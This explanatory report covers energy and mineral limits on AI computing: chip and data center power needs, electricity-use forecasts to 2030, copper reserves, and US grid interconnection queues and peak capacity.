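# Energy and mineral limits on AI computing, and whether they limit economic transformation

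## What AI computing is made of and how a physical limit can bind

Artificial intelligence runs on computing power, or compute, which physically depends on chips, electricity, the metals in chips and power equipment, and land with a strong enough grid connection. Companies use compute both to train models on large amounts of data and to run the finished models to produce answers or actions, which is called inference. Demand for both uses has grown very fast. *AI scaling*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Power plants, transformer factories and mines do not expand that quickly. Economists, engineers and AI companies disagree about how much this mismatch will hold back the economic growth that automation might bring.

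### From an answer back to the mine

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word question, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy, and a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 10-watt bulb uses 0.6 watt-hours in about three and a half minutes. At the scale of power stations, the usual units are the gigawatt, a billion watts, and the terawatt-hour, a trillion watt-hours. Drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours.

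At that rate, one gigawatt running for an hour would cover about 1.7 billion short replies. AI still draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, partly because agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks such as writing software, read and write far more text per job than a chatbot does. Training also adds to the load. A recent leading model takes around 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train, and Ostrovsky notes that developers use many times the compute of the final training run on experiments and dead ends.

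AI calculations run on chips, mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), about as much as a running microwave oven. Each GPU starts as part of a wafer, a disc of extremely pure silicon 300 millimetres across. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes the steps. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the developed pattern leaves bare. They repeat this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries trillions of transistors. A second plant usually cuts the wafer into chips, tests them and packages the good ones. It packages AI chips with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Very few firms can do any of this. TSMC of Taiwan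 fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest patterns.

Chips that work on the same problem have to exchange data fast, so operators pack them tightly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a rack that holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It uses more than 100 kilowatts, ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center that does not run AI. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and moving air cannot remove it fast enough. Instead, liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, and equipment outside the building releases it into the air. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, counts 1,296 chips in its current 72-GPU rack, including memory.

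A data center needs more power than its GPUs use. Epoch AI estimated how much by multiplying three ratios: 1.53 for the other parts inside each server, 1.14 for networking and management equipment, and 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses at peak load. Together they come to 2.44, so a 1,000-watt chip needs about 2,440 watts of site capacity. The ratios rely on the specifications of one NVIDIA system, and cooling equipment alone can differ twofold in efficiency. Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that will serve OpenAI, covers an area larger than 450 soccer fields and should draw 1.2 gigawatts when complete. By Epoch AI's estimate, that is enough power for slightly under half a million 1,000-watt chips.

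Electricity enters a campus like this through a substation, where transformers lower the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level the buildings can use. Some of the power plants that supply it are far away on the grid, and others are on the campus itself, which is called on-site or behind-the-meter generation. The plan at Abilene was to start with the campus's own gas turbines and add a grid connection as it grew. Natural gas supplies about 40% of the power for US data centers, according to an International Energy Agency figure in The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026).

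The supply chain for AI computing starts with mined materials. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) lists copper, silicon, gallium, germanium and rare earths among the materials in chips and data centers, and notes that one very large data center campus can contain almost as much copper as a medium-sized mine produces in a year.

### Reserves, lead times and substitutes

How much copper there is depends on whether one counts resources or reserves. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material in or on the Earth's crust that someone could extract profitably now or might be able to later. Reserves are the much smaller part that could be extracted profitably at the time of the estimate. The agency compares reserves to a mining company's working inventory, because companies explore and prove only as much ore as their business needs.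 Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, gives world copper reserves of 980 million tonnes, against 1.5 billion tonnes in identified resources and an estimated 3.5 billion more in undiscovered deposits.

Neither quantity measures lead time, which is the wait between ordering something and having it in service, whether it is a transformer, a turbine or a whole mine.

The effect of a shortage also depends on how easily buyers can replace the scarce input with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how much buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of one, a 1% rise in an input's relative price reduces its use relative to the other input by 1%. At zero, buyers use the two inputs in the same proportions whatever the price. A company with ten chips and enough electricity for six would then get only six chips' worth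 of work, because electricity is the bottleneck.

Real inputs range across this scale. Aluminum can replace copper in power cable, as Flanagan notes. Helium, which cools wafers during etching, is close to zero. A Moody's analyst told Fortune (2026) that "there is no viable substitute at scale."

### Five kinds of limit

A limit binds when loosening it would raise output. Many limits do not bind, because some other input runs short first. A limit can bind in at least five ways.

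A physical limit can raise costs. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, and natural gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) found that higher energy prices would affect TSMC very little, because electricity cost the company under 3% of its 2024 revenue. Data centers are more exposed. Running an H100, an older NVIDIA chip, takes roughly $1,000 of electricity a year at US prices, while renting it out brings in over $15,000. If the price of power doubled, the owner would lose about another 7% of that income. Owners would not shut down a finished data center over that, but a 10 to 20% rise in total costs could stop some planned ones from being built.

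Delay is a different kind of limit, because buyers have the money and what they need exists or soon could. When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid. The company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines and ran on those while it waited for transmission upgrades, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

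A limit on how much of an input can be produced each year constrains the whole industry, even if each buyer experiences it as a delay. According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chips in late 2025. Its manufacturers can raise their total yearly output only by adding production capacity, so a company that ordered earlier or paid more got its memory sooner but left less for others. Prices also rose for the makers of phones, cars and game consoles, who buy from the same suppliers.

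When people talk about running out of a resource, they usually have a fixed stock in mind. The gas that an on-site turbine burns is gone for good, but scrap dealers can recover copper from an old building. AI has also used little of the copper stock so far, and the forecast that Van de Graaf cites for data centers in 2030, a little over half a million tonnes a year, is about 0.05% of today's reserves.

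Finally, one supplier can cut everyone off, by choice or by misfortune. The Persian Gulf supplied around a third of the world's helium before the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked it. In April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively expected chipmakers to get through by outbidding other users of helium, such as the operators of hospital scanners. Outbidding can secure an input that has no substitute as long as other sellers remain, but it wouldn't help if TSMC's plants stopped, because no other company could supply leading AI chips in similar numbers.

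### How mixing them up spoils a forecast

Different kinds of limits end in different ways, so a forecaster who mistakes one for another will misjudge both how large the problem is and how long it will last. The most common mistake is to treat a long wait as proof that something is running out. The median US power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Works in Progress argues that America has the electricity, and that the delay arises because grid operators take years to study and approve each new connection. A forecaster who blamed the wait on exhausted supply would predict a permanent ceiling, when a better approval process might fix the delay.

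That diagnosis is mostly persuasive but slightly too simple, because if plants wait long enough to connect, the delay causes a shortfall. The same article reports that the main Texas grid operator forecasts too little power to meet demand in summer 2028, and that PJM, the largest US grid, failed in 2025 to buy enough future generating capacity.

Copper reserves are not a fixed stock. In 1970 world reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since produced about 712 million tonnes, two and a half times that amount, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million tonnes. Dividing the 1970 reserves by yearly output would have given a depletion date that has already passed. USGS attributes the growth in reserves to new discoveries, fuller exploration of known deposits, and changes in technology and prices that made poorer ore worth mining.

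Optimists make the opposite mistake when they overlook limits on flow because stocks are large or prices are low. Copper in the ground doesn't help a buyer who needs metal next year, and the world's mines produced only about 23 million tonnes in both 2024 and 2025. Ostrovsky reasons that energy costs little compared with hardware, so operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power. This explains why they would pay, but not when the power would arrive. He argues that companies can install gas turbines quickly, and points to xAI, which brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. But whether all companies can do this in the same year depends on how many turbines manufacturers build, which is a limit on flow.

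### The two claims

One side holds that physical limits will stop or sharply curb AI-driven growth. The idea is common in the news. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026), for example, begins, "The AI economy is being constrained by the physical world." *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) develops the idea more fully, drawing on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that modelled population, industry and agriculture on a finite planet. The 2025 paper argues that AI growth feeds itself, because better models attract investment, which buys the chips and power for better models still. This growth slows as it nears what its surroundings can support. Companies can postpone a limit, for instance by building power plants, but Bhardwaj and colleagues think this deepens the industry's dependence on energy and distracts it from using less. They write that growth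 always ends, "either by design, or by disaster." In the worst case, it damages the systems that support it, and activity overshoots and then collapses.

This is a useful description of how limits can interact, but the diagrams show causes and effects without quantities, so readers can't use them to work out whether the ceiling is twice today's compute or a thousand times as much.

The other side holds that physical limits are temporary costs that money and engineering remove. Ostrovsky expects that US power supply will probably rise to meet demand. Ho, Edelman, You and Denain promise to explain "why power is less of a bottleneck than you think" in a December 2025 newsletter that appears in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The history of copper reserves supports this view, but the history of American electricity is weaker evidence for it. Ostrovsky points out that prices stayed roughly flat after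 the early 2000s, but so did demand. That record doesn't show how suppliers would cope if demand doubled.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, argue that the US grid cannot add capacity fast enough for the largest AI companies, and they predict that by 2028 on-site generation will power at least half of the data centers added each year. This could mean that the grid has hit its limit, or that companies can pay to get around it. Which interpretation is right depends on how much on-site generation costs, how many companies can adopt it at once, and which input runs short next.

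The time scale matters just as much. Over the next few years, lead times are the main limit. Over a few decades, the main limit is how fast whole industries can expand, and the planet's limits matter only in the long run. A delay also matters more when it interrupts faster growth. In the literature on AI and economics, "explosive growth" means world output rising by more than 30% a year. At 30%, an economy doubles about every 2.6 years, so a five-year wait for equipment would last nearly two doublings. The same wait would barely affect an economy growing at 3%.

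## How much electricity AI uses and how fast demand is growing

How soon AI reaches a limit on electricity depends on how much it uses now and how fast its use is growing. Most estimates start by counting chips, because AI companies publish little about their electricity use but chipmakers have to report their sales.

### From chips to gigawatts

The power a data center needs follows from a short formula:

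facility power = number of chips × power per chip ÷ the chips' share of facility power

Epoch AI uses a ratio of 2.44 watts at the site for every watt at the chip, so chips get about 41% of a site's power. A 1 GW site therefore has about 410 megawatts for its chips, enough to run about 410,000 of them at 1,000 watts each. Such a site draws as much electricity as around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

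The chips' 41% share applies when the whole site is running at full load. Over a year, cooling and electrical losses usually take a smaller share. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that cooling and electrical losses add about 15% to the electricity used by computing equipment at AI sites, compared with the 40% that Epoch AI allows at peak. Using 15% in the formula raises the chips' share to about half. A grid operator planning a connection needs the peak figure, but the yearly one is better for estimating energy use.

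Energy consumption also depends on how heavily the chips are used. Smith and colleagues assume that by 2030 servers running finished models will average only 20% of their computing capacity, because operators must install enough for the busiest hours. They also assume that an idle server draws 20% of its maximum power. A server running finished models would therefore average at most 36% of its maximum power over the year (20%, plus a fifth of the remaining 80%). A training server, which they assume will average 80% of capacity, could average up to 84%. Two sites with the same grid connection can therefore use very different amounts of energy, and multiplying a site's capacity in gigawatts by 8.76 gives only an upper limit on its annual use in terawatt-hours.

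### What AI uses today

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. It multiplied the number of chips by their maximum power, then by 2.5 to account for the rest of the data center. For comparison, electricity demand peaks at around 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands.

Ostrovsky's worldwide figure for mid-2026 is the newest but less precise, at tens of gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and expects similar growth in 2026. Since new chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, tripling compute roughly doubles the power it needs. At that pace, the total power needed would have passed 40 GW by mid-2026.

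Actual consumption is lower than capacity. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that all data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew by 50%. They used 155 TWh, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which draws on the same IEA data. That average of about 18 GW fits reasonably well with 30 GW of capacity in December, because there were fewer chips earlier in the year, buyers had not yet installed all of them, and few ran at full power all the time.

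Our World in Data estimates that AI uses about 0.5% of the world's electricity and 2% of America's. Data centers of all kinds use about 1.5% and 5%, respectively. These shares are uncertain. S&P Global estimates that all data centers used 788 TWh in 2025, about 60% more than the IEA's estimate. Cryptocurrency mining, which only S&P counts, explains up to two-thirds of the gap, and the rest probably comes from different assumptions about how heavily operators use their equipment.

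The largest sites are growing faster than the total. Epoch AI found that the record power capacity of computing equipment at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. At those rates, power grows 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, so the record site does about 40% more computing per watt each year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest site in November 2026.

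### Energy per query and per agent task

Estimates of the electricity used to answer a simple chatbot question have settled at around 0.3 watt-hours. Google reports a median of 0.24 for a text prompt to its Gemini model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given an average of 0.34 for ChatGPT, without explaining the calculation. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) uses servers' text output speed and power draw to estimate a median of 0.31 for large models, with the middle half of estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. The paper argues that widely cited earlier figures were 4 to 20 times too high because they did not reflect how companies run models at large scale. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours is higher partly because it also counts model development.

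Longer tasks use far more electricity. When Oviedo and colleagues modelled answers 15 times as long as usual, as when a model reasons at length before replying, the median rose to 3.91 watt-hours per answer. Spencer and colleagues estimate that when an AI agent makes four to six calls to a model, the GPUs use about 1.1 watt-hours without reasoning and 50 with it. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, doubles the higher figure to 100 watt-hours to include the rest of the data center. At that rate, 24 such tasks a day would use 2.4 kilowatt-hours, about as much as one tumble-dryer cycle.

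The agent figures are rough. They come from a benchmark of one freely available model, and companies that serve millions of users run their models more efficiently. But an agent that writes software for hours makes many more than six calls.

Energy use per query is also a poor guide to AI's total consumption. Ritchie uses an example from the IEA report in which people send chatbots ten billion queries a day, four times the number ChatGPT reported in mid-2025. At one watt-hour each, a high estimate, these queries would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of what AI-focused data centers used in 2025. Training doesn't obviously account for the rest. The final training run of Grok 4, a large model that xAI released in 2025, took about 0.31 TWh. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI that people use outside chatbots, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation,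 but companies don't publish the breakdown needed to check this.

Agents could quickly increase AI's electricity use. A billion agent tasks a day at 100 watt-hours each would use 36.5 TWh a year, ten times as much as those ten billion chatbot queries.

### Efficiency and the rebound effect

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI, so the energy needed for a given calculation halves roughly every two years. Software has improved faster. Ho and colleagues (2024), cited by Spencer and colleagues, estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Together, these rates would cut the energy for a task of fixed difficulty about fourfold a year. Some measured gains are much larger. Google reported that the energy per Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year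 to May 2025, and Spencer and colleagues put the recent drop per AI task at tenfold a year or more.

Total electricity use equals the number of tasks multiplied by the energy each one takes, so it falls only if efficiency improves faster than use grows. So far, use has grown faster. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity, they did about 15 times as much work. This calculation is crude because it assumes that training and every other use became more efficient at the same rate, but it does show that work grew much faster than electricity use. The number of active users at major AI companies rose only threefold over roughly the same period, so much of the extra work must have come from heavier use by each person or business.

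Some of this growth is a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes a service cheaper and people use more of it. When the extra use outweighs the saving, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption. Mytton states in *AI data center energy in 2026* that cheaper AI increases total use if demand is elastic, meaning it responds strongly to price.

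Lower prices can't fully explain the growth in use, though. Epoch AI reports that the cost of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, while demand for coding and other agents grew very quickly. Software may still have made each task cheaper, but customers were also paying for things that earlier models could not do. This matters for forecasts because when efficiency gains slow down, growth driven by lower prices should slow too, but growth driven by more capable models may not.

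Because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, the rebound comes mainly from chips and software that do more work for each dollar of hardware. Where power is the bottleneck, an operator that installs more efficient chips will usually run more computing on the same grid connection, so its electricity use stays the same.

In the 2010s, companies held down data centers' electricity use while digital services grew by moving their computing from inefficient server rooms to large cloud facilities. Mytton argues that AI cannot repeat this saving because its developers already use efficient facilities. If cooling and electrical losses add only 15% to the electricity used by an AI site's computing equipment, eliminating them would save about 13% of the site's total. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew by more than that in four months of 2025. Any large saving has to come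 from chips, from models, or from using the equipment better. Oviedo and colleagues think such improvements could cut energy per query by a further factor of 8 to 20.

### One training run and all AI use

The growth in power needed for training runs equals the growth in compute divided by the improvement in chip efficiency and by the increase in run length. Longer runs need less power because they spread the same calculations over more days. Epoch AI and EPRI, a US electricity research institute, used this relationship in a 2025 study of the largest training runs. Compute for these runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, while power had been growing 2.2-fold a year and had passed 100 megawatts.

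Epoch AI and EPRI expect chip efficiency to keep improving at its past rate but the length of training runs to grow by only 10 to 20% a year, because many already last more than 100 days and developers want to try new ideas sooner. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year while efficiency improves by 40% and runs lengthen by 15%, power grows about 2.8-fold a year. The study projects a range of 2.2- to 2.9-fold, so the largest run would draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Even 4 GW is about twice the 1.9 GW that Epoch AI reports for all of OpenAI's data center capacity at the end of 2025.

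The high end should carry less weight. It assumes that developers who can't lengthen their training runs will build larger clusters of chips instead. They might train with less compute. The study also did not model whether anyone could supply that much power.

AI as a whole would need far more power in 2030 than a single training run. Epoch AI and EPRI think more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide is plausible, including more than 50 GW in the United States. The difference in energy is even greater, because a training run ends after a few months. At full power for 100 days, a 4 GW run would use about 10 TWh and a 16 GW run about 38 TWh. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to use 465 TWh in 2030.

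Training also seems to be a shrinking share of AI's power demand. In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI described that demand as split about equally between training, experiments and inference. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of the power that US AI servers drew in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030. A company planning the largest training run needs several gigawatts at one site, or at a few closely connected ones. Inference can run in many places, so its growth matters more for how much electricity countries have to generate.

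### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasters begin with different evidence. The IEA estimates future electricity use from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* describes this method in the IEA's 2025 report, and the IEA used it again in 2026. Smith and colleagues use the same approach for the United States. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) bases its forecasts on data centers that companies are building or have announced. Its low forecast assumes that most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning will be running by 2030, according to the American Public Power Association. Other forecasts extend trends in chip production, including one by the research organization RAND that appears in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

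| Forecast | What it covers | 2030 figure |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 base case | All data centers, world | 945 TWh |
| Spencer and colleagues, IEA 2026 base case | All data centers, world | 950 TWh, including 465 TWh at AI-focused sites |
| Smith and colleagues | All data centers, US | 649 TWh (range 521–843) |
| EPRI, low | All data centers, US | About 380 TWh |
| EPRI, high | All data centers, US | About 790 TWh |
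| Epoch AI and EPRI | Largest single training run | 4–16 GW |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | All AI, world | Over 100 GW |
| RAND | All AI, world | Up to 327 GW |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in units. The IEA's 465 TWh is an average of 53 GW over a year. In 2025, average use was 18 GW, and chip capacity reached 30 GW by December. If that ratio holds, the IEA's figure implies about 90 GW of capacity, close to Epoch AI and EPRI's figure. Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW, but they calculate that it would require 148 GW of grid connections, because data centers use only about half of the connection capacity they request.

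Other differences reflect real disagreement about demand. The IEA's 2025 report forecast that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than Smith and colleagues forecast with similar methods. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip and server shipments, and their assumptions are more recent. Their figure may still be somewhat high, since they assume that every custom AI chip made for companies such as Google goes to a US data center. But cutting all AI chip shipments by 15% lowers their forecast only to 578 TWh. The forecast is more sensitive to how operators run the chips, and rises to 782 TWh if inference servers are somewhat busier and draw more power when idle.

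The IEA's forecast that electricity use at AI-focused sites will triple from 155 TWh in 2025 to 465 TWh in 2030 looks cautious. It implies growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If the 2025 rate continued, these sites alone would use nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030. The agency expects shortages of equipment, grid connections and memory to slow growth, which is reasonable for the next two years. But its base case has about 20 GW of AI servers shipping each year by 2030, while Spencer and colleagues cite analysts who think current memory production could already support up to 25 GW. A new chip factory takes about two years to open, so memory need not hold shipments at that level until 2030. RAND's figure of 327 GW is at the other extreme. Reaching it from 30 GW would take growth of about 60% a year for five years, with no shortage slowing it.

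### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AI's electricity use have a short track record. Total data center use grew in 2025 as the IEA had projected, but the starting point of the Berkeley laboratory's 2024 forecast was a little high. Smith and colleagues now estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the laboratory's range. Fewer GPUs had shipped than the data then suggested, and people in the industry said that inference servers were much less busy than the laboratory had assumed. The new forecast for 2028, 464 TWh, is still in the middle of the old range because each new chip draws more power.

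EPRI revised its forecast much further. In 2024 it expected data centers to use 4.6% to 9.1% of US electricity in 2030, according to its *Powering Intelligence*. Its 2026 range is 9% to 17%, so the new low is about the same as the old high. The main reason was a surge in projects announced or under construction. This is weaker evidence than a rise in measured consumption, because developers can announce projects and never finish them.

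Older forecasts are a reason to be cautious about all of these. Mytton reviewed 258 estimates of data center energy use from publications between 2007 and 2021 and found only two sources that he considered reliable. He doubts today's highest scenarios because the incentive to save energy has eventually worked before. His argument is stronger for the 2030s than for the next few years. An EPRI researcher told E&E News that a more efficient server would have to spread very quickly to make much difference to power demand through 2028 (*Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*).

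Near-term forecasts of consumption are also partly forecasts of supply. Ritchie notes that the IEA's four cases for 2030 all fall within about 100 TWh of its base case, despite very different assumptions about demand and efficiency. Data centers take years to build, and shortages of chips and power limit how many can open by then. The 950 TWh is therefore an estimate of what the industry will manage to run, and AI companies might want considerably more. The forecast is not evidence that supply will be sufficient, because it already assumes that shortages will hold some companies back.

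## Connecting a data center: the grid, its equipment and local consent

The shortages assumed in forecasts for 2030 often start at the grid connection. A data center needs a high-voltage line, the equipment to use it and permission from local government, and getting any of these can take longer than constructing the building.

### From request to agreement

American grids have separate queues for power plants and large electricity users, which work in much the same way. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) defines an interconnection queue as the list of proposed plants undergoing the impact studies that a grid operator requires before construction.

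A company planning a 300-megawatt data center usually begins with a request to the utility that owns the local transmission lines. Engineers then carry out a system impact study, adding the data center to a computer model of the grid at its busiest hour to find lines and transformers that would overload. Each overload requires an upgrade, and the study estimates how much the upgrades will cost and how long they will take. The company can withdraw after seeing the estimate. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point, according to Works in Progress. If the company stays, the grid operator works out the physical connection and gives a second quote. The two sides then sign an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts building.

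Who pays for grid upgrades depends on how a project applies to connect. In PJM, the grid that runs from New Jersey to Chicago, a power plant in the main queue pays the full cost of upgrades that the grid would not otherwise need. Data centers mostly apply through the local utility, which spreads the cost of local upgrades across everyone in its zone. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, describes both arrangements in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

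Transmission costs are large for a utility but small for an AI company. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of new demand in Virginia, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment, or $1.2 billion per gigawatt. Stargate Abilene should cost well over $40 billion for 1.2 GW, so transmission at the same cost per gigawatt would add less than 4%. An AI company would gladly pay that to connect sooner, but the connection process gives it few ways to do so.

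### Where the queue breaks down

Grid operators have traditionally studied connection requests in the order they arrive and charged very little for a place in line. Developers therefore file requests before they have customers, or file the same project at several locations to see which is cheapest to connect. Longer waits make this worse, because a developer who can't predict the cost or date of a connection has more reason to hold several places at once.

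When a project withdraws, the grid operator may have to redo finished studies of other projects. Suppose one project needs a new line, and the operator studies the next project on the assumption that the line will exist. If the first project drops out, the operator can no longer count on the line and has to study the second project again. The second project may then have to pay for the line itself. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a 242-megawatt wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had opened.

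Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they have filed since 2000. Of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and developers had withdrawn 75%, according to July 2026 figures from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported by the American Public Power Association. Developers withdraw more than 40% even after signing an agreement.

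Operators have responded by studying projects in groups, so that one withdrawal changes the results less, and by asking for larger deposits and proof that developers control their land. FERC made this approach standard in 2023. The backlog peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of that year and fell to 2,061 GW two years later. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts it at 1,919 GW in June 2026, after developers withdrew 245 GW in six months and added 224 GW. Works in Progress, writing that same month, incorrectly says the backlog has only grown, and argues that the reforms miss the underlying problem. It proposes auctioning places in a fast track, so that developers with the most valuable projects would pay to go first, and this might well work better.

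Queues have shortened, but the plants that get built are not yet connected any faster. The median time from request to operation rose from 55 months in 2023 to more than 60 months in 2025. A typical plant that opened in 2025 applied around 2020, before most of the reforms, so this number should be among the last to improve. Interconnection.fyi reports that timelines did shorten in the first half of 2026.

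The queue for large users is now the more inflated of the two. Data centers had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, for 143.5 GW by October 2025. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that by April 2026 ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of large-user requests, over 87% of them from data centers, on a grid whose record demand is about 86 GW. SemiAnalysis regards 311 GW of these requests as phantom demand. Nationally, it counts over a terawatt of requests from large users, about three-quarters of the combined capacity of all US power plants, so the total is a very poor guide to how much electricity data centers will use.

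### The busiest hour

America can have enough electricity for most of the year and still have none to spare for a few hours of it. Works in Progress can therefore be right that the country has enough, while *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published in early 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, can also be right that it has "effectively no 'spare capacity.'"

Power plants have to produce electricity at the moment people use it, so grid operators plan for the hours when demand is highest, typically on very hot or very cold days. The rest of the time, much of the system is idle. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity went unused for half of 2024. A data center that runs around the clock could use some of that idle capacity, but it would also add its full demand during the busiest hours.

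PJM rates each type of power plant by the share of its maximum output that can be relied on in those hours. Its ratings, which CSIS uses, are 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. On these ratings, covering a data center's one gigawatt of new demand at the peak would take about 1.3 GW of gas plants or 7.7 GW of solar panels without batteries. Solar farms average about a quarter of their maximum output over a year, so those panels would generate nearly twice as much energy as the data center could use. Half as many panels would roughly match its yearly use, but the grid would still be short of power at the peak.

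CSIS applied the same ratings to the whole country. The maximum output of American power plants grew by 172 GW between 2010 and early 2025, to 1,318 GW, but the output available at peak demand stayed flat or fell, because much of the growth was wind and solar replacing coal. The adjustment is rough, as CSIS acknowledges, because solar is worth more at the peak in some regions than in others. The stagnation went unnoticed while demand was also flat, but that will change as demand grows. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that North America's grid reliability watchdog expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 GW in ten years, 69% more growth than it expected a year earlier.

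Location also limits power delivery. When the lines out of a windy or sunny region are full, grid operators have to leave its cheap plants idle and run expensive ones closer to customers. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost US grids $11.5 billion in 2023. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, CSIS reports waits of up to seven years for power. Developers who can build elsewhere are doing so, and Atlanta had more data center capacity under construction than Northern Virginia in the first half of 2026, according to a property firm's survey reported by Vincent (2026) in *CBRE*.

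### Texas and PJM

ERCOT connects power plants faster than any other US grid operator, largely because of a rule called "connect and manage." A plant can start selling power before the utility has finished the upgrades the plant needs, provided it cuts its output when the grid is under stress. Other organized grids offer a similar option, but 87% of requests by capacity choose the slower, guaranteed connection. This is because PJM and several others pay plants to be available at times of high demand, and a plant without a guaranteed connection can't collect those payments. Texas has no such payments and instead lets prices rise very high during shortages, so a plant there loses less by connecting early.

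PJM's queue was so backed up that its rules still have a separate track for requests made between April 2018 and September 2021. Yet copying Texas's rule would solve only part of PJM's problem. A plant that has to switch off when the grid is under stress supplies cheap energy for most of the year but adds little at the peak, and Texas still faces a forecast shortfall in 2028 despite the rule. PJM expects its peak demand to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW of that. It needs plants that run when supply is tightest, and wires to carry their output.

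In January 2026 PJM's board adopted its own "connect and manage" plan, but this one applies to customers. Some new data centers would connect before there was enough generation to supply them, and would have to cut their power use before PJM took emergency measures. A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, similarly requires large users to accept curtailment. They must also pay at least $100,000 for a study and show that they control their site. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings slowed after the law took effect.

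### New rules for large users

Federal rules have governed how power plants connect to the grid for more than twenty years, but until recently each utility largely decided how to connect large customers. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to standardize that process. FERC began with individual grids. In December it ordered the grid operator PJM to write terms for data centers that share a connection with a power plant, including service for those willing to limit how much power they take from the grid.

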